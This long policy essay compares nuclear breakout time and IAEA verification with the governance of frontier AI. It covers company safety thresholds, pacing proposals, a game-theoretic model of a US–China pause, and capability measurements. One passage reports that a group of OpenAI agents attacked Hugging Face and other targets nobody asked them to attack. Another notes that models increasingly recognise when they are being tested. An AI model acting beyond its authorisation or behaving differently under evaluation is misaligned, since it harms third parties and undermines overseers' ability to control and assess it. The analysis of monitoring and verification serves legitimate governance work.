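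A restriction on AI research is most like the 2015 deal's restriction on developing better centrifuges, and has no close counterpart among nuclear materials. Iran broke the centrifuge restriction, and its engineers kept what they learned by doing so. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level. Monitoring people with the relevant skills is feasible while there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. It becomes much less useful once AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

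Governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or spy on their critics. Scher also raises this objection, and thinks some of the mechanisms might prove undesirable on closer inspection.

### What companies promise to do when a model becomes capable enough

The large AI companies have set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, based on whether a model can do things such as help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The frameworks also cover automated AI research, because a model that could do it might help produce better successors faster than people could check them. The table gives the AI research thresholds from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

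| Company | Threshold | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely | Better protection against theft, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from a model with bad goals to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic | AI progress speeds up so that two years' worth happens in one | Still better protection against theft |
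| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's framework made its "Critical" level a trigger for a halt, although OpenAI would decide for itself when it had reached that level. The framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

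Under its 2025 policy, if a model needed security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company would stop training equally capable or stronger models until the security was ready. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. According to TIME, the company kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

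Kaplan's argument has some merit, and governments make it too. Iran stopped observing its limits a year after the United States left the 2015 deal. But if a company can drop its threshold when competition gets intense, the threshold gives little protection just when the company is most likely to reach it.

A government could set the thresholds instead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define when automated AI research becomes too risky. If research passed that threshold, officials would consider moving researchers and chips to safety work, defensive technology and wider use of existing AI. Research wouldn't stop automatically, and Fist and Khan aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

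Fist and Khan also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. This capability threshold comes close to a precursor in the nuclear sense, because the report would be due before any harm occurred. As with the California law, the only consequence would be that the government is informed.

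A model that can break into computer networks is closest to a weapon, so a test for that ability detects an existing danger. A model that automates AI research is more like an enrichment plant, because the main danger is what it might produce next. In both cases the test comes only after training, and its result may be misleading. Scher points out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what goes into it. A surprising score is therefore grounds for further investigation, like an anomaly in IAEA accounting, but isn't proof of a breach by itself.

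### Slowing down without stopping

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about "pacing", which means controlling the speed of AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The statement doesn't specify when to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it understated the risk, and compared it to engineers promoting a bridge that might collapse.

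The signatories asked for government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei treated that incident as an alarm, although no company or government had agreed in advance how to respond to one.

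Amodei's essay has a three-step plan: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. His outline sets no threshold for any step, and he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, suggests five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

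The length of the wait is easy to measure, but someone has to judge whether a new model is *significantly* more capable, which is the condition that starts the wait. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, Anthropic decides whether its own model advances the frontier.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary version is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where people could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while the legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because Anthropic's rule restricts only the newest model, and older models and human researchers can keep working during the wait. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*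 (2026), Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says Anthropic may extend the delay.

Anthropic also postponed the first, large-scale stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This is a real pause in frontier training, but Anthropic set the conditions and will judge whether it has met them.

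Amodei still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The November essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but no outsider could check whether that condition had been met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was ahead in it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

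### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has published several proposals. One of them, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Applying this definition would require someone to choose the capability threshold.

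Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to slow AI development without measuring capabilities. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift compute from research on making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, capabilities research starts with 64% of compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

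The proposed cap on chips used for sensitive work is the clearest measurable limit among the pacing proposals, and it resembles the Iran deal's limit on centrifuges. AI companies would keep their chips but use fewer of them for that work, much as Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in storage. Both limits are weak because the owner could return the equipment to its old use fairly quickly. The cap would begin on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had detected a danger.

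Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, aims for a much longer delay. Governments put off superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", an adaptation of the Cold War idea that neither side would attack if both could destroy each other. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. They estimate that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act. The plan sets a target date, so governments would still need to decide what to measure along the way.

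| Pacing proposal | What starts the response | Can outsiders measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | No |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Only once somebody defines "significantly" |
| Fist and Khan's thresholds | A level of risk that a federal agency would define | Not yet |
| Larsen and Dean's compute cap | A date, January 2027 | Yes, and auditors could check compliance |

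All these plans need a way to check what companies do, and a deal with China would need one that each government can verify for itself. Fist and Khan report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how chips are used. They warn that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments can more easily check that a data centre is switched off than what it is computing.

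### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also halted, the two countries might have a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced the halt globally.

Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about the United States slowing down first. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. How well this works depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, which outsiders can't easily measure.

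The United States and China have made diplomatic contact over AI but have not agreed to limits on training. After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the November essay, Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

The hotline could be useful in a crisis, and officials could one day use it to report that a developer had passed a threshold. The two governments would first have to agree on that threshold and on how to check each other's data centres.

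## Can a breakout time be calculated for AI?

A limit on training compute is easier to negotiate if both sides can work out how much time it buys. For uranium, they divide the enrichment work still needed by the work a plant can do in a year. The same division is possible for AI:

training time = required FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer actually gets, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about as fast as an H100, and gets 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take

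10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Halving the number of chips would double the time, so negotiators could trade chips against days much as they could trade centrifuges against uranium. The 29-day figure excludes the research beforehand and the testing afterwards, just as a uranium breakout time excludes weaponisation. But the 10^26 in the formula is a bigger problem than anything the formula omits.

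### Efficiency gains shrink the required compute

Making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 193 separative work units (SWU) if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails. A better centrifuge does this work faster, but no discovery will reduce the amount required. AI researchers, however, keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer computing operations.

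Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Later estimates are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale and estimated about sixfold a year. The table shows how long the same 100,000 chips would need in later years to reach the capability that takes 29 days now.

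| | 1.7-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 17 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| After two years | 10 days | 3 days | 19 hours |
| After three years | 6 days | 26 hours | 3 hours |

A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four at the threefold rate. The draft's restriction on research would slow this fall in required compute if it worked. Without such a restriction, monitors must either cover a lot of compute from the start or keep extending their coverage, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

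A single yearly multiplier is a simplification, though. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If many improvements are like this, a small secret cluster would gain less than the table suggests, and a compute ceiling would stay effective for longer.

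California's law applies its frontier-model rules above 10^26 operations, a threshold that better algorithms have already made look dated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

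The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to misuse them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the first dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right about what matters. That amount is unknown, but the disclosure is a reason to lower estimates of it.

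Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed tying limits to pretraining loss as well as other measurements. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. A limit on loss would adjust for better algorithms automatically, because it would apply even if a developer reached it with less compute. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

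### Catching up with a rival that has stopped

The training-time formula treats each developer in isolation. In an agreement between two countries, each also needs to know how quickly the other could overtake it by cheating. Gan (2026) tries to calculate this time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an AI pause.

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Their capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it copies what the leader has already worked out:

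follower's progress per month = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If copying initially contributes four times as much to a follower's progress as its own research does, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. It had kept pace mainly by copying, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that copied nothing would need only six months. To estimate how long a rival will take to catch up, a leader therefore needs to know how the rival has been keeping pace as well as how far behind it is.

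In the full version, the follower's research also speeds up as its chips and models improve. Gan adjusts this version so that the catch-up time starts at 12 months, with copying supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress.

If both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months but keep installing chips, the gap doesn't change, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Better centrifuges shortened Iran's breakout time under the 2015 limits in a similar way.

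### The response window and the price of monitoring

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. This resembles Heinonen's calculation for Iran, except that the AI window keeps shrinking even while everyone complies. Inspectors who notice cheating ten months after it starts would be in time if it started at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it started in month 12, because the follower would then overtake the leader within 8.61 months.

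Monitoring has to be intensive enough to make cheating a bad bet. Gan supposes that inspectors would discover a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, so that over a window of w months

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The model then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. If a country is caught cheating, its rival restarts and both race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches 32%, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383.

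The countries also have to be willing to pay. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. If monitoring costs 27 for each unit of m, they can afford at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. The shortest window in which that much monitoring still deters is

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time drops below this critical window after 18.9 months of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

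| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never possible |

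If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops at month 31.8, because the pause would end on schedule at that point, before a cheater could catch up.

### Which inputs are assumed

Nearly all the inputs to Gan's model are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% share for copying follows from those two numbers and the rest of the model. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The payoffs are based on assumed values for survival and for control over the future, and on assumed probabilities of catastrophe of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The monitoring cost of 27 is also invented. Gan acknowledges this and states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The figure of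 18.9 months is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty would last.

The finding that catch-up time falls is much better supported than the date, since a country that keeps adding chips can cheat faster. If an agreement also stopped countries from adding chips, as the Iran deal capped centrifuges, the catch-up time in the model would stop falling.

Three other assumptions are more doubtful. One is that a country thinking of cheating will coolly weigh the odds. A 32% chance of detection deters a country that does, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. The IAEA sometimes plans its sampling for a 90% chance of detection. Reaching 90% within the initial 12-month window would require 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate the countries in the example would pay for.

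The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The temporary lead is therefore worth cheating for only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for instance to attack or to extract concessions.

The leader's threat to restart may also be a bluff, especially if the leader greatly fears AI. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, where racing from the start of the pause brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay behind than join the race. Monitoring then can't deter cheating, because getting caught would have no consequence. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation is possible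 only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### How fast the measured abilities have grown

Gan's model measures capability on an abstract scale. The nearest real measurement is the *time horizon* used by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about six and a half months. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

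At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. It would grow more than sixteenfold in the fifteen months the IAEA's board took to refer Iran to the Security Council.

Individual measurements are very uncertain. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR had just measured about 12 hours for one new Claude model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the old test. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes about 13 months, so the uncertainty about this one model was equivalent to more time than the Iran deal's one-year breakout time. Adding harder tasks to the test should reduce the uncertainty for a while.

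Cyberattack tests have shown an even more abrupt change. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the details:

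| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the head of the institute had expected it to hold for "a lot longer". AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and nobody was actively defending the network, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company. But the success rate went from zero to 100% with no model in between, which is a problem for using such tests as triggers, because anyone waiting for the rate to start rising would have had no earlier warning.

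Governments would also have to consider how quickly an ability spreads. If a follower were three months behind instead of six, and had been copying as heavily as in the worked example, the constant-speed formula would give it a catch-up time of six months. That is less than the critical window of 6.89 months, so no pause could start on those terms. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. A country can download these and have the model without training anything, so a calculation of training time does not cover this case.

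### Why the cause of the speed-up matters

A breakout time based on recent trends is reliable only if those trends continue, and AI may be starting to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

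The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects the simpler explanation that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning as OpenAI did, only later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced the technique, and Anthropic's models had a speed-up of similar size in late 2025. Each company has sped up once. AI coding assistants can't explain OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

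If nostalgebraist is right, the current pace might hold steady, and a breakout estimate based on it would be roughly usable. If AI is causing the speed-up, the pace should keep rising as models improve, and the estimate will be too long by an amount nobody can calculate yet. The timing argument is a good reason to doubt that AI explains most of the speed-up, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI.

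The speed-up may also cover fewer abilities than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Other dangerous abilities could advance at quite a different pace.

Outsiders can't easily settle any of this. METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures would be useful for a breakout estimate, but for Iran the comparable figures came from inspectors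 who had weighed the uranium themselves.

### The missing end point

Uranium breakout time is the time a country would need to produce one significant quantity. Critics dispute the size of that quantity, but inspectors everywhere use it. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, so an analyst can get almost any breakout time by changing the endpoint.

Take the current time horizon of 27 hours and three arbitrary thresholds for danger:

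| Danger begins when a model can do | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| A week of skilled work (40 hours) | 2 months | 4 months |
| A month of skilled work (167 hours) | 9 months | 17 months |
| A year of skilled work (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 40 months |

Better measurements could eventually show which column is right, but not which row, because the right row depends on what a model with a given time horizon could do to the world and how much of that governments would tolerate.

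The units are also a problem. Every SWU of enrichment is the same amount of work, so analysts can add and subtract them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. A small step in a test score may be a large step in what the model can do, or the reverse. Tests can still rank models fairly well, which is enough for a rule that forbids anything better than a named model, but calculating a breakout time also requires knowing how far a model is from the threshold.

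Governments could instead take the threshold from an existing policy. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest level, for cyberattack ability, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. If governments adopted "Critical" as the significant quantity for cyberattacks, the breakout time would already be zero. If they set the threshold at the ability to attack a defended national power grid, they would need a test that nobody could safely run on a real grid.

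For a precursor such as automated AI research, the calculation also needs an equivalent of the IAEA's conversion times, an estimate of how long it takes to get from the precursor to the dangerous technology. The IAEA's estimates can be checked against what Los Alamos did in 1945. Nobody has yet gone from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses every human scientist, so that interval can only be forecast. Gan uses 18 months, and reports that the medians of the AI Futures Project's published forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, while their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the interval is nine months, governments that waited for automated programming before acting would have less time than the IAEA's board took to report Iran in 2026. If it is fifteen years, a halt triggered by automated programming would come more than a decade before the danger it was meant to prevent.

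## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

The missing end point is a serious gap, but the comparison can still be useful in other ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others treat the failed 1946 plan for international control as a warning, or as proof that governments have seriously discussed drastic proposals before. Hatz argues that even a mismatch can be informative, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

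That is a good defence of the research, but copying a particular nuclear rule makes sense only if AI shares the features that rule depends on. The analogy can also be used to argue against restraint. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes a commission that in 2024 urged Congress to start "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
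|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material, which few countries can make | Advanced chips, about 90% of them from one company | Yes, for now |
| Visibility | Secret plants are hard to find, but uranium leaves traces | Large data centres are easy to find, small ones are not | Partly |
| Gap between civil and dangerous use | Power reactors typically use 3.5–5% uranium, bombs usually 90% | The same model can serve both | No |
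| Copying | Each kilogram takes the same work again | A copy costs almost nothing | No |
| End point | A bomb | No agreement | No |
| Parties | Governments | Governments, but companies make most of the decisions | Partly |
| Who has to stop | States without bombs | Whoever is ahead | No, it is reversed |

### Chips as the scarce input

The comparison is strongest on supply. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. No company or country controls that much of the uranium supply. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out.

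Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a closer comparison by likening AI training to enrichment. Enriched uranium becomes part of the bomb, whereas chips, like centrifuges, can be reused once the work is done. An inspector who has accounted for every chip therefore knows how much work a country could do, but not which models it already has. The IAEA normally accounts for nuclear material, so the nearest precedent for a register of chips is the count of centrifuge parts under the 2015 Iran deal. The agency has since lost track of those parts and says it can't restore the count.

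Rules about chips also need a workable definition of an AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the United States found one when it revised its export controls in October 2023. Buyers then turned from legal workarounds to large-scale smuggling, which is a problem of enforcement rather than definition.

Compute may well limit who can build a leading model, but *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials shouldn't infer from this that compute also measures how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon. The objection is sound, but it weakens the case for rules against misuse more than the case for a halt in frontier training. A halt requires only that leading models take a lot of chips, and even that becomes less true as algorithms improve.

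The supply of chips may not stay this concentrated, because China is investing heavily in making its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that governments will lose their leverage over chip-making by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Efforts to control uranium have never had a comparable deadline. Chip-based monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work that started in April 2026, when Ansari published these figures, would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

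### What outsiders can see

Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, and enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. But a large data centre is easy to see. Belfield shows a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside the nuclear plant that powers it, and considers both sites easy to detect and monitor.

Smaller sites are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts of power, and concludes that a state which already had the chips could probably hide them. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about 19 months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than six days to reach the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A state could also link several hidden clusters. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained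 models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep pace with the most advanced AI development.

Secret nuclear plants have been hard to find too. Baker lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as countries that built them under comprehensive safeguards without the IAEA noticing. The agency seems to learn of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence services, and inspectors looking for hidden chips would probably depend on the same help. Hidden chips are somewhat harder to find than secret nuclear plants, but the problem is not completely different.

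Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

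### Telling civil from dangerous use

An inspector who knows that a data centre is training a model still has a harder job than one at an enrichment plant. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares AI chips to centrifuges. The same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long it runs and how the operator arranges it, and the same chips can train a model for social benefit or for crime.

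Uranium for a bomb is measurably different from uranium for a power station, but Shavit notes that training an AI model for harmful uses differs from training one for harmless uses at most in the code and data. Often even these are the same. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

Most civil users don't need highly enriched uranium, so a country that makes it, as Iran did, is expected to explain why. AI has no comparable level of capability that civil users rarely need, because customers most want the most capable models. A compute threshold can identify the biggest projects, but a developer that crosses it has an ordinary commercial reason to do so.

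AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the approach "conceptually flawed", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong argument against regulating all AI like plutonium, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only a few enormous training runs. Such a rule could be worthwhile, but its supporters would have to admit that it stops useful work along with dangerous work.

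Governments could try to create a gap between permitted and restricted AI systems where none exists. Hatz cites Hickey (2024), who concluded from a study of a US–Soviet missile treaty that AI systems need to become more "distinguishable" before inspectors can tell the two apart. For example, manufacturers might limit the connections between chips so that customers could run models on them but not train large ones. Ansari reports that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt the value of such limits because researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A similar hope in 1946, that plutonium could be "denatured" to make it unsuitable for weapons, was not fulfilled.

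### Kilograms and copies

Nuclear accounting works because uranium doesn't multiply. Whatever goes into a plant has to stay there or come out, so a theft leaves a shortage, even if measurement error sometimes hides it. A thief who takes one significant quantity has roughly enough for one bomb and would have to steal again to make another.

A model's weights are a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised copy easier to notice. But sending one terabyte at a gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, and the thief can then make as many copies as the storage allows.

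Copying also rules out remedies that work for uranium. When Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, inspectors could measure what was left. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors, but they could not confirm that it had kept no copy elsewhere.

Some AI developers release their models' weights to the public. Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general capability (quoted in Gibbons). According to Hatz, Sastry, Heim and colleagues recognised in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that releasing weights could undermine controls on chips.

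A developer can pass on a model's abilities without passing on its weights. Ansari describes a scheme in which a company trains a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A register of released models would miss the teacher.

Chips still limit what people can do with a copied model, because running many copies at once takes a lot of chips. But Ansari found almost no research on how to govern running models rather than training them. Until somebody solves that problem, timing matters more for AI than for uranium. Governments that find a secret uranium stockpile can at least try to seize, dilute or bury it, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. An AI halt therefore has to take effect before the dangerous model exists, or at least before its weights leave the developer's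 control.

### A frontier in place of an end point

Nuclear negotiators knew from Hiroshima what they wanted to prevent. When Baker compared the two technologies in 2023, a major difference was that some of AI's dangers were still speculative. The danger of cyberattacks is less speculative now that OpenAI's models have repeatedly broken into AISI's hardest test network, but the loss of control that many supporters of a halt fear most is still speculative.

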